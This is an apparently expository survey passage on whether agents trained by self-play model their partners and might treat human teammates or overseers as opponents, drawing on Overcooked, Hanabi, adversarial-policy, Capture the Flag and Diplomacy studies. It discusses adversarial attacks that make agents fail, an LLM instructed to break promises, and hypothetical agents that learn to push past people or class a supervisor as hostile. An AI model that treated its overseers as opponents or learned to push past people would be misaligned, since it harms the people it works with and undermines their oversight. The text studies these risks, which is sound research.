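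Matiisen and colleagues first had to change the training to make the test fair. Under the standard method, each agent developed a favourite landmark, and in successful games one agent went to the same landmark 99% of the time. A probe can predict such an agent's destination almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. These preferences also made the agents work poorly with unfamiliar partners. When two simple programs occupied the other landmarks and left an agent its least favourite, the group covered all three landmarks in as few as 2% of games. Shuffling the agents' order from game to game removed these fixed roles.

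*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) examines when such models form. The study used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a reward for every soup they deliver. The agent had a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one moment to the next as a kind of memory. It had no dedicated part for predicting its partner and received no reward for doing so.

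Partners had to wait between actions, and the length of the wait varied by partner and by job (preparing ingredients or serving soup). The waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 time steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in the tests. The agent always waited 2 steps. It also had an extra action that set which of the two jobs its partner did. If a partner was quick at serving but slow with ingredients, the agent could earn more by finding this out and assigning that partner to serve.

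Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three baselines. One had no memory, one had trained with a single partner, and one had trained with the full range of partners but couldn't choose their jobs. Across five kitchen layouts, the full agent earned more than the agent without memory and the single-partner agent. Its partners also spent more of their time on the job they were faster at.

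To find out what the agents had stored, the researchers recorded their hidden states over 20 games with each of 46 partners in each of the five layouts. They then trained linear probes on these states to predict the partner's speed at each job, excluding the agent without memory because it has no hidden state. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agents gained experience with their partners. Accuracy was highest for the full agent, lower for the single-partner agent, and lowest for the agent that had met every kind of partner but couldn't direct them.

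Training with varied partners therefore wasn't enough by itself to make an agent model them. An agent that couldn't act on the differences between its partners stored less about those differences than an agent trained without any. The researchers saw the same effect when they made the agent itself faster. It then depended less on its partner and settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities.

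The stored information also changed when the partner did. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent whose partner occasionally changed, then tested it in 600-step games where a partner with the opposite strengths replaced the first one halfway through. Soup production fell and then recovered, and the hidden states moved towards those the agent normally had with partners of the new type. "Blind" agents, which could observe only their own square of the kitchen, still averaged 9.43 soups a game with unfamiliar partners, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory. These scores show that the blind agents adapted, but they are weaker evidence of an internal model than a probe would be.

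The probes may overstate what the full agent knew about its partner. An agent that has just told its partner to serve soup may keep a record of that decision, which is a clue to the partner's speed, so the probes may partly be detecting the agent's own plan. The experiment also couldn't test whether an agent represents its partner's goals, because speed is a fact about ability and every partner was working towards the same soup.

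### An agent that only ever meets itself

Opponents in ordinary self-play vary much less than the partners in Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen task. Training against older copies, as OpenAI did for Dota 2, adds some variety, but the copies are all versions of the same agent and are all trained to win. The agent can influence its opponent by bluffing or blocking its way, but close to equilibrium it gains little from identifying which opponent it faces. Both conditions that favoured partner models are therefore weak.

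Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested the effect of varied opponents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen habits. The agents weren't told which kind they were facing and had to work it out from the other player's moves. Agents trained against the simple programs learned to identify an opponent's habits and adapt to them within a single 100-round game, and agents trained against the full mixture came to cooperate with each other.

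In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that trained only against another learning agent ended up defecting against each other, and so did agents that were given their opponent's identity at the start and had nothing to infer. Weis and colleagues conclude that without varied opponents, agents have no incentive to develop a general ability to work out whom they are playing. This setup differs from adversarial self-play because the prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game and two separate learners aren't quite copies of each other. But the explanation should apply at least as well to self-play, where the other player is even more familiar.

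A self-play agent probably learns a lot about how the other player behaves but very little about telling one player from another. If one network plays both sides, it can also predict its opponent's move from what it would do in the same position. When it encountered an overseer, such an agent would have a detailed model only of itself and no practice in recognizing that the overseer is a different player.

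It is hard to use a probe to test whether an agent trained by zero-sum self-play expects the other player to be hostile. Training a probe requires contrasting examples, such as fast and slow partners, but in these games the other player is always an opponent. A probe could therefore score 100% by always answering "opponent", much as Matiisen and colleagues' probe could score well by always naming the same landmark for the agent that nearly always went there. If a self-play agent does expect opposition, that expectation may be built into the fixed weights of its network and never appear as a signal that switches on and off.

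### Losing to an opponent that lies down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Policies* that agents trained by self-play often lose to an opponent that hardly tries to play. If self-play gave agents a good understanding of their opponents, they should beat this one easily. The team took simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, and froze their networks. They then trained a new opponent, the adversary, against each of these victims for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long.

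In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. An adversary playing the blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without the adversary touching it. The adversary wins 86% of games this way, while an ordinary blocker wins 47%.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its observed position with a typical starting position that never changed.

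| | Games an ordinary blocker wins | Games the adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner sees the blocker** | 47% | 86% |
| **Runner can't see the blocker** | 78% | at most 1% |

Seeing an ordinary blocker helps the runner, so its network must use some information about the other player. But seeing the adversary makes the runner lose.

Unfamiliarity can't fully explain why the runner loses to the adversary. Opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of games against the runner, although they won up to half in a penalty shoot-out. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the victims' internal activity during games with an ordinary opponent and measured how well activity against other opponents matched it. The adversary produced the least typical activity, but random movement came close. Since random movement almost never beat the runner, a shift in activity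 isn't enough to make it lose. The adversary seems to have found particular unfamiliar positions that lead the runner to act badly.

The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo wrestling a player loses by falling, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% of games against a second victim and 45% against a third. Gleave and colleagues report that it won at most 12% when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, which gave the adversary fewer joint positions to use in confusing its victim.

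The runner has an opponent model by the broad definition. It normally uses the blocker's position, presumably to anticipate where the blocker will go. But a runner that represented the blocker as trying to stop it, and could judge whether the blocker was able to, would run past a blocker lying in a heap on the floor. The runner seems to have learned which responses suit the postures of upright opponents, and those responses fail when it sees a posture that its training opponents never adopted. The experiments don't rule out that the runner has a richer model that breaks down on strange input, as a person's judgement of length does in an optical illusion. In either case, the model is reliable only for the kinds of opponents the runner met in self-play.

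Gleave and colleagues note that the victims' losses show they hadn't reached an equilibrium with their training partners. The victims had learned to guard only against what those partners did, which was much less than the worst an opponent could do. Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but a new adversary then beat the retrained runner by tripping it.

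These results add malfunction as a fifth possible explanation for the warehouse robot's detour. A supervisor may look as unlike a self-play opponent as a robot lying on its back does, and seeing her could make the robot swerve or stall without any forecast, caution, spite or lost reward causing it. The results with random and motionless opponents suggest that this would be uncommon unless she happened to do something the network handles especially badly.

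### Friend or foe

Researchers have found information about other players' speed, destinations and goals inside trained agents. No known study from 2025 or 2026 probes a self-play agent to see whether it also represents another party as an ally or an opponent. The closest work is on language models that play games with hidden roles.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three language models using a party game called The Chameleon. Every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) treats the game as zero-sum between the chameleon and everyone else, so an ordinary player has one opponent, hidden among its allies. In the 2026 study, linear probes on the models identified the chameleon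 more accurately than chance, and more accurately than the models themselves did when asked.

This is close to a friend-or-foe probe, but the rules already stated that one player was an enemy, so the models only had to work out which one. The probe may also have been detecting a suspiciously vague clue rather than anything like "this player is against me". The models hadn't been trained by self-play for the experiment, and there was no overseer.

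Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether such beliefs affect a model's play by pushing its internal activity towards a chosen belief. In simple two-player games, where the belief concerned the opponent's strategy, play moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In The Chameleon, they altered beliefs about the secret word, not about who the chameleon was. The models would have earned more in about 95% of the two-player games if they had acted on the beliefs that the probes decoded, so a network can evidently contain useful information and make poor use of it. Even if researchers used a probe and found that an agent classed its overseer as an opponent, they would still have to show that this affected its behaviour.

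Other recent work relies on what models write. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewards a model for correctly listing the players it suspects of being werewolves, the hidden enemies in one such game. Because the training rewards these beliefs directly, it can't show whether they would form without that reward. *MafiaScope* (2026) compares what agents report about other players' roles in the game Mafia with their true roles, which helps researchers distinguish wrong beliefs from bad decisions. But Sobotka and colleagues' results suggest that a model's reports can be less accurate than its internal information.

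In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) probed the internal states of a model they had instructed to deceive its partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The probe perfectly separated promises the model meant to break from those it meant to keep, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere. Because the probe reads the model's own intentions towards the other player, it doesn't show what the model thinks the other player intends.

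Recognising that a partner is cooperative may also change an agent's behaviour less than one would expect. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes agents that estimate how cooperative their partner is and, separately, give some weight to that partner's interests. Learning that the partner was cooperative made them only slightly more cooperative, and agents that gave the partner's interests little weight mostly kept defecting.

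A direct test would need an agent that sometimes plays alongside another player and sometimes against it, with that player's skill and likely next move the same in both cases. A researcher could train a probe to tell teammates from opponents in those games, then apply it when a supervisor appears. But this agent would have had teammates, while the worry about self-play concerns agents that have only had opponents. To address this, the researcher could give two agents the same mixed training, train one of them further on a long period of pure competition, and compare how the probe classifies the supervisor in each. The researcher would also have to replay the mixed games afterwards to check that the probe could still tell teammates from opponents in the agent that had gone on competing.

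## Why do self-play agents work badly with human partners?

Developers also use self-play in common-payoff games, where the agent plays with a copy of itself as its partner. Agents trained this way have never gained anything by beating another player, yet many get in people's way. They block corridors, wait at the wrong pot and give hints that no human understands. Competition can't have caused these problems, so they show how much trouble self-play alone can cause a human partner.

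### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues ran the founding experiment in the research version of Overcooked, which they built and which Mon-Williams and colleagues later used to study partner models. In this cooking game, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for them to cook, then put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. The five kitchens require different kinds of coordination. In Cramped Room the cooks easily bump into each other, in Coordination Ring they have to agree which way to walk round a loop, and in Forced Coordination neither can make and deliver a soup alone.

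The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. On each half they trained a network to copy what people did, which is called behaviour cloning. One clone was the training partner for a new "human-aware" agent, and the other, the proxy human, stood in for a person in the tests. They compared the human-aware agent with agents trained by ordinary self-play or by population-based training.

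The self-play and population agents scored very well with their usual partners. With the proxy human, they struggled to match even a clone that had only imitated people, and the human-aware agent did much better. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the proxy was a worse cook than a copy of the agent. To measure how much, the researchers trained another agent directly with the proxy. The self-play agents scored well below that agent too, so the proxy's mistakes explain only part of their poor scores.

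Practice with a clone of human play might also have helped because the clone behaves more erratically than a copy of the agent and so leads the agent into more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because they saw the same pattern in a planning program that computes a fresh plan from any position. The program planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible, and the human proxy was much slower. They acknowledged, though, that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss, and suggested training one agent on many kitchens.

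Carroll and colleagues then tested the agents with 60 real people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which a clone can't do.

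Their descriptions of what went wrong are openly speculative, but they are the best evidence of what the agents were doing. One kitchen has two pots, and the self-play agents used only the top one. An agent would wait for the human to deliver the soup from that pot while the human was filling the other. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually expected everyone to walk in one direction during a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so they and the agents kept colliding until the human gave way.

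The researchers also used each agent's policy to predict the human's next action, reasoning that a self-play agent in effect expects its partner to act as it would. The self-play policies predicted people badly, and the clones predicted them fairly well, which shows that people don't play like self-play agents. But the researchers compared actions and didn't probe the agents' networks, so the result doesn't show that the networks contained any forecast of the human.

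### Ten levers

The collisions have a simple mathematical explanation, which *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a game about levers. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. They can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0.1 points on average. Now suppose that matching on one of the levers earns only 0.9 points.

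Two copies of an agent learning by self-play start by pulling levers at random. When they happen to match, they earn a reward, so they pull that lever more often, until both always pull the seventh, for example. This is a convention, an arbitrary but shared way of solving a coordination problem. The pair now earns the full point every time, and neither copy can gain by switching levers on its own. But another pair, trained separately, may have settled on the second lever, and agents from the two pairs would earn nothing together.

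| Lever the agents settle on | Average reward with a copy | Average reward with a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| **One of the nine that pay 1** | 1 | 0.11 |
| **The one that pays 0.9** | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The right-hand column shows cross-play, in which researchers pair separately trained agents to test how well each works with an unfamiliar partner. With nine equally good levers, two such agents choose the same lever one time in nine on average.

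Competition tends to break up habits like this. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that opponents in a zero-sum game keep pushing each other into new situations, whereas two cooperating copies stop exploring once they have found a strategy that works. This is partly why self-play produced champion Go players but inflexible partners in cooking tasks.

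Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, changes the partner an agent practises with. Before each game, the training program shuffles the labels of anything that the rules treat as interchangeable, and does so differently for each player. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

E over φ of [J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, J is their expected reward together and φ is a random relabelling. An agent that always pulls "lever seven" now has a partner whose lever seven could be any of the nine, so the pair earns 0.11. No shuffle can move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays the same. Other-Play therefore settles on 0.9, the one lever that ordinary self-play would never choose.

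Other-Play solves zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner the agent has never practised with, but only when the levers have no names or positions that both players recognise. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) makes that condition explicit by defining a class of "label-free" games. People nearly always have labels to go by. Hu and colleagues cite the puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. A person facing ten numbered levers might well pull the first, and an agent trained with Other-Play would have no reason to expect that.

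The method was tested in Hanabi, a cooperative card game where each player sees the other's cards but not their own. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards of each colour in order, and three mistakes end the game. Players can give only a few hints about each other's cards, so agents give the hints extra meanings. One self-play agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

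Self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but 2.52 with separately trained ones. Shuffling the colours during training raised the average with separately trained partners to 15.32. That average reached 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which of their cards were playable.

Twenty members of a board game club played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. Three mistakes ended 85% of the games with the self-play bot and 45% of those with the Other-Play bot. Yet the same self-play bot scored 20.99 with bots that differed from it only in their random starting point. Separately trained agents can therefore learn the same conventions and still play in ways that people don't understand.

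### Practising with good and bad cooks

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it with many different ones, a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that different agents could settle on different conventions. They kept three versions of each agent: one untrained, one that had reached half its final score, and one fully trained. They then froze all of these versions and trained a new agent to play well with them. Because the frozen partners could not learn, the new agent had to adapt to them.

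Practising with the weaker versions was essential. An agent that had done so delivered 10.6 soups a game together with a cloned human, and 8.6 with an untrained partner. For an agent that had practised only with fully trained partners, the figures were 4.7 and 1.0. That agent was little help to a beginner even though it had met 32 sets of conventions, because all its partners had been experts.

Strouse and colleagues call self-play agents "brittle and stubborn collaborators", which they attribute to the agents only ever having to coordinate with themselves. In a study with 114 people, teams delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population that learned together, or agents trained with a model cloned from human play. Participants also preferred it to all three. The Fictitious Co-Play agent used the two pots about equally,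 as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant noticed that some partners moved around them, while others got "stuck" until the participant moved out of the way.

Later methods try to make better use of a varied group of partners. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) splits the agent into an upper part, which chooses a skill based on the partner's behavior over time, and a lower part, which carries it out. An extra reward makes the skills differ, since otherwise they tend to become the same. The agent outperformed the methods it was compared with when playing with simulated partners, a model trained to imitate human play, and real people. Other researchers have made the group of partners more varied by training them to score badly with one another, but this technique has its own risks.

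### Practising in many kitchens

Jha and colleagues ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They still trained each agent only with a copy of itself, as in ordinary self-play, but varied the kitchen. Their program can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and they reserved the five original ones for testing.

Agents trained in a single kitchen, including those trained by Fictitious Co-Play, scored zero on 100 new kitchens. Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned sequences of movements, such as going to the third square from the left, rather than the idea of cooking onions and delivering soup. An agent trained in many kitchens could work in new ones with partners it had never met.

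Eighty people then played with the agents, half of them in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit, where cooks do best by passing onions across a counter. The many-kitchen agent had never trained in either kitchen, but its teams outscored teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had. Teams with E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict that partner's actions, scored higher still. But people found the many-kitchen agent the least frustrating and the most adaptable. It also collided with them least, and the researchers noticed that it got out of people's way even when this could lower its reward.

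This result rules out the simplest explanation of the failures, that training only with itself makes an agent inflexible, because the many-kitchen agent also trained only with itself. In one kitchen, two copies can settle on walking clockwise and keep doing so without further adjustment. A new kitchen has no established route, so an agent has to take account of where its partner is. Jha and colleagues suggest that avoiding collisions is a general norm that the agent learned because it helps almost everywhere.

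But varied surroundings don't always stop conventions from forming. In a later experiment, two agents had to go to the same goal, out of two, and stay there, which is roughly the lever game with two levers. Agents trained on many arrangements of the goals did well in new arrangements with familiar partners, but much worse with unfamiliar partners.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment, combining the two remedies in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Jha and colleagues had already tried something similar by adding E3T's partly random partner to training in many kitchens. The resulting agent scored about 28 on the original five kitchens, compared with 131 for the agent trained without that partner, apparently because the training was too varied for the network to learn from in the time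 available.

The new method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains several agents by self-play across many kitchens and keeps early, middle and late versions of each. Even these agents formed different habits, with some tending to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise from the same spot in Coordination Ring. The researchers then freeze them and train a new agent with all of them, again across many kitchens.

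To help the new agent cope, they also train it to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. Its objective is the expected reward minus λL, where L is its prediction error and λ sets how much that error counts. The next state depends on the partner's move as well as the agent's own, so the agent can predict it well only by learning something about the partner. Agents trained without this prediction task did clearly worse with separately trained partners.

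Seventy-three people each played one game with this agent and one with each of five others, including those from Fictitious Co-Play and many-kitchen training. Teams with the new agent scored highest. After each game, participants rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way" and "The agent's behavior was frustrating" from 1 to 5. The new agent got lower ratings than the others for interference and frustration, and higher ratings for adapting to the player.

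The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately in games where the team scored well. A linear probe could also classify the agent's partner as an early, middle or late version, and this became easier as the game went on. The same test failed on the agent trained in many kitchens with only a copy of itself as a partner. In games with people, those the probe classified as "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the probe's labels matched reported experience only loosely.

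The agent acted on this information. In one position in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, apparently relying on the partner to bring another. With a poorly trained partner, it was more likely to walk to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Zhang, Liang and colleagues say the agent stores a broad estimate of its partner's skill, not the partner's specific intentions. Like Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents, it only had partners who shared its reward, so storing whether a partner was an ally or an opponent would not have helped it.

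### Where Hanabi stands

The remedies that work in kitchen games have been less successful in Hanabi. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built proxies for human players using more than 100,000 two-player games from a public website. They first trained the proxies to imitate the players, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for straying from human habits. The table shows how other agents scored with these proxies over 1,000 two-player games.

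| Training method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning** | 21.04 | 22 |
| **Training with a cloned human** | 19.41 | 20 |
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | 14.01 | 16 |
| **Other-Play** | 13.91 | 19 |
| **Ordinary self-play** | 10.16 | 14 |

The human proxies averaged 22.76 with each other. Off-belief learning came closest to that score, and it used no human data. It begins by training agents to take hints at face value, which prevents the private codes that self-play produces. Other-Play had a median of 19 but a much lower mean, which suggests that it often plays well but sometimes fails completely, since a team that makes three mistakes in this challenge scores zero. Fictitious Co-Play's mean was only slightly higher than Other-Play's, even though it trained with 144 partners.

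More recent results show an even larger gap between how well agents coordinate with each other and how well they coordinate with people. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that one variant of self-play averages an almost perfect 24.43 with separately trained copies, but only 11.64 with a bot from the human-AI challenge. Off-belief learning scores 19.70 with that bot, and coding agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 score 13.68 and 11.08.

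Human players also have private codes. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), competitive Hanabi players learn theirs from a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions. The human proxies come from games in which people used this system, so they represent trained players more than people in general. A newcomer who hadn't learned the conventions would presumably misread some of these players' hints too, without being hostile. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies with real people, so a high score on their table is only indirect evidence that an agent would be a good partner for humans.

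### What hostility would have looked like

None of these studies reports that an agent treated its human partner as an opponent, and several of the failures suggest that the agents instead expected too much of their partners. The cook that waits by the top pot, for example, is relying on the human to collect the soup. An agent that expected hostility would have had no reason to wait. It would have expected the human to waste onions or block the delivery counter, and planned ways around that.

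In the lever game, as in the aisle game, a guarded agent would mix its choices to get the same small reward on average (about 0.099) whatever its partner did, while a self-play agent always pulls the same lever. In a kitchen, a guarded agent would avoid plans that depended on anyone else and carry every soup itself. One of Strouse and colleagues' participants complained of partners that "acted independently", but an agent might also work alone because it never learned to do anything else.

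Spite is the hardest explanation to reconcile with these games, because an agent that spoils its partner's soup loses the same 20 points as its partner. The reported collisions happened when the human was on the route the agent would have taken anyway, whereas a spiteful agent might have left its own route to block the human.

The collisions somewhat resemble Chicken, where a driver holds course to make the other swerve. But two copies that both walk clockwise rarely meet head-on, so the agents had little chance to learn that pushing works, and they didn't keep learning during the tests with people. If an agent did keep learning, it might find that humans give way, and it might then start pushing on purpose. It would then have learned a tactic for getting past people, without aiming to harm them.

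The best explanation for the failures is that the agents misread people whose habits differed from their own. This fits Carroll and colleagues' game trees, where the agent goes wrong because it expects a skilled partner. It also explains why exposing agents to different habits, abilities and kitchens helped, without anyone teaching them that humans were friendly.

None of the researchers set out to look for hostility, which makes its absence from their reports weaker evidence that the agents lacked it. In surveys, they asked participants whether an agent got in the way, which both clumsy and hostile partners do. The participants were also fellow players who couldn't override or stop the agents, so the results provide little evidence about overseers. And because the agents had trained only in cooperative games, the studies can't show whether competition would have made them hostile.

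Agents trained by cooperative self-play provide a baseline for studying the effect of competition. A researcher could train one agent by cooperative self-play and another by competitive self-play, then pair each with a person in the same kitchen. If both agents blocked the person equally often, competition would not be needed to explain the blocking. If the competitive agent blocked her more, the researcher could ask her to switch routes. An inflexible agent would keep to its own path and no longer block her, while one that was trying to obstruct her would follow.

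## How do agents trained to win treat humans on their own side?

Many competitive games have teams, so an agent trained only to beat opponents can still have allies. Agents trained by cooperative self-play to cook or play Hanabi got in people's way even though they had never had a rival. Agents trained to win have also been rewarded for hindering other players, so we can learn more from how they treat a human who joins their team, bargains with them or shares their airspace.

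### OpenAI Five with human teammates

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, controlled each hero on its team with a separate copy of one network, so each copy's four allies were always copies of itself. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the developers subtracted the opposing team's reward from the agent's own, which made the game zero-sum between the teams.

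In April 2019, OpenAI let people take some of those places. Well-known figures from the Dota community played alongside three bots at a public event, and for four days anyone could join a mixed team online. The bots had never trained with humans. OpenAI had considered such a match the year before but assumed it would need dedicated training, and its staff were surprised by how well the bots managed without it. Testers said they felt supported by their bot teammates. One player, Sheever, recalled that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point" (Viper is a Dota character). She imagined that the bot trusted her to know what she was doing, but said she didn't know. If she was right, the bot overestimated its partner, as the self-play cooks did.

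WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports 18,689 players in the cooperative mode and 15,019 in the competitive mode. OpenAI reported that the bots won 99.4% of their 7,257 competitive games but gave no win rate for teams of humans and bots. The evidence that the bots cooperated well with humans is therefore mostly anecdotal.

### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 agents together on a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and players can tag opponents to send them back to base. For each game, the training program picked four agents of similar skill and split them at random into two teams, so an agent's ally in one game could be its opponent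 in the next. Agents therefore had to tell allies from opponents by the teams in the current game.

These agents did earn reward for obstructing others. Each agent began with rewards for events such as tagging an opponent or a teammate capturing a flag, and penalties for events such as an opponent capturing one. Training then adjusted the size of each reward to help the agent win more games. Later in training, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing a flag both doubled.

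Forty people with experience of similar games then played in randomly mixed teams. They couldn't communicate and didn't know which players were agents. Two people playing together captured an average of 16 fewer flags a game than two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then they had a 5% chance of winning. Yet participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, according to *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019). PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* reports that most of the teammates people preferred were machines. People may simply have liked teammates who helped them win. The ratings can't reflect a general liking for AI, since nobody knew which players were agents.

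The researchers also found one neuron in the network that was active only when the agent's teammate held a flag, and another that tracked whether an opponent held the agent's own flag. The network thus represented teammates' and opponents' actions separately, which is fairly close to a friend-or-foe signal. But the neurons tracked who had a flag, which the game partly displays on screen, and not what a player intended.

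### Good teammates or just good players?

Carroll and colleagues object that the mixed teams in both games may have done well because the agents were strong players, not because they coordinated with people. The Capture the Flag agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their attempted tags hit, compared with 48% for people. Jaderberg and colleagues later trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human players still won only 21% of games against them. Faster reactions don't fully explain the agents' success, but the agents could have won through better navigation or tactics without coordinating with anyone.

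The ratings used in the tournament can't settle this, because they assume that a team is as strong as the sum of its members. If d is the difference between the two teams' total ratings, the predicted chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula has no term for how well two particular players work together, but a researcher could use it to look for poor coordination. If a person and an agent have a 60% chance of winning based on their ratings but win only 45% of their games, the shortfall suggests that they work together badly.

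A further test removed the opponents and left two copies of an agent to collect flags. Agents trained in the full game averaged 37 flags a match, compared with 44 for agents trained specifically on this task and 14 for the game's scripted bots. Competitive training evidently didn't stop the agents from working together without opponents. But their partners were copies of themselves, and the cooking agents trained by self-play also did well with copies, so the result may not carry over to human partners.

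Agents may instead classify humans by the team labels used in training. The network receives much the same input for a human on the red team as for any other red player, so a red agent would treat her as a teammate. This would explain how OpenAI Five could play with people at all, and the random teams in Capture the Flag would have strongly encouraged agents to rely on team labels. This reading is also compatible with Carroll and colleagues' objection, because an agent can classify someone as an ally and still coordinate badly with her.

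These human teammates wanted the same result as the agents and had no power to correct or stop them, so they were not overseers. If team labels determine whom an agent helps, we can infer little from its good treatment of teammates about how it would treat a supervisor, who belongs to neither team. We can infer even less about a Go program, which has never had a teammate. A researcher could test whether labels have this effect by having the same person play in the same way, first as a teammate and then as an opponent, and finally stand on the map with no team colour.

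### Diplomacy, where nobody has a fixed ally

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players with no assigned teams compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Everyone moves at once, and players can use their units to support each other's units as well as their own. The scores always add up to the same total, so the game is zero-sum overall, but two players can gain together at the expense of the other five. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

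In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It reached superhuman performance in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, they tested it with agents that had learned from human games. One of these agents did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA, and a single DORA did badly when it played with six of these agents. If DORA were simply weak, it would have done badly in both cases, so it had apparently learned a way of playing that worked only with copies of itself, much like the agents in the lever game.

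The remedy was a penalty for departing from human play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), each player maximises

u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected score of policy π and τ is a policy that imitates people. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ and is zero when they are identical. Suppose an unusual plan would raise the expected score by 0.02 and has a divergence of 1. With λ at 0.1 the penalty outweighs the gain, but with λ at 0.0001 the plan is worthwhile. The new agent, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players have a range of λ values, while using a very low one itself for most of the game. It therefore expects fairly human-like play from others but is freer to pursue its own score.

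Sixty-two people played 200 games, each with one agent and six humans. They knew an agent was present but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| **Diplodocus-Low** | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| **BRBot** | Learning the best response to imitated human play | 23% | 6 |
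| **DORA** | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

An equal share would be 14.3%, so DORA did about as well as an average player. The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

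Another agent began with a network trained on human games, but its moves still drifted away from those of people as it continued training through self-play with no penalty.

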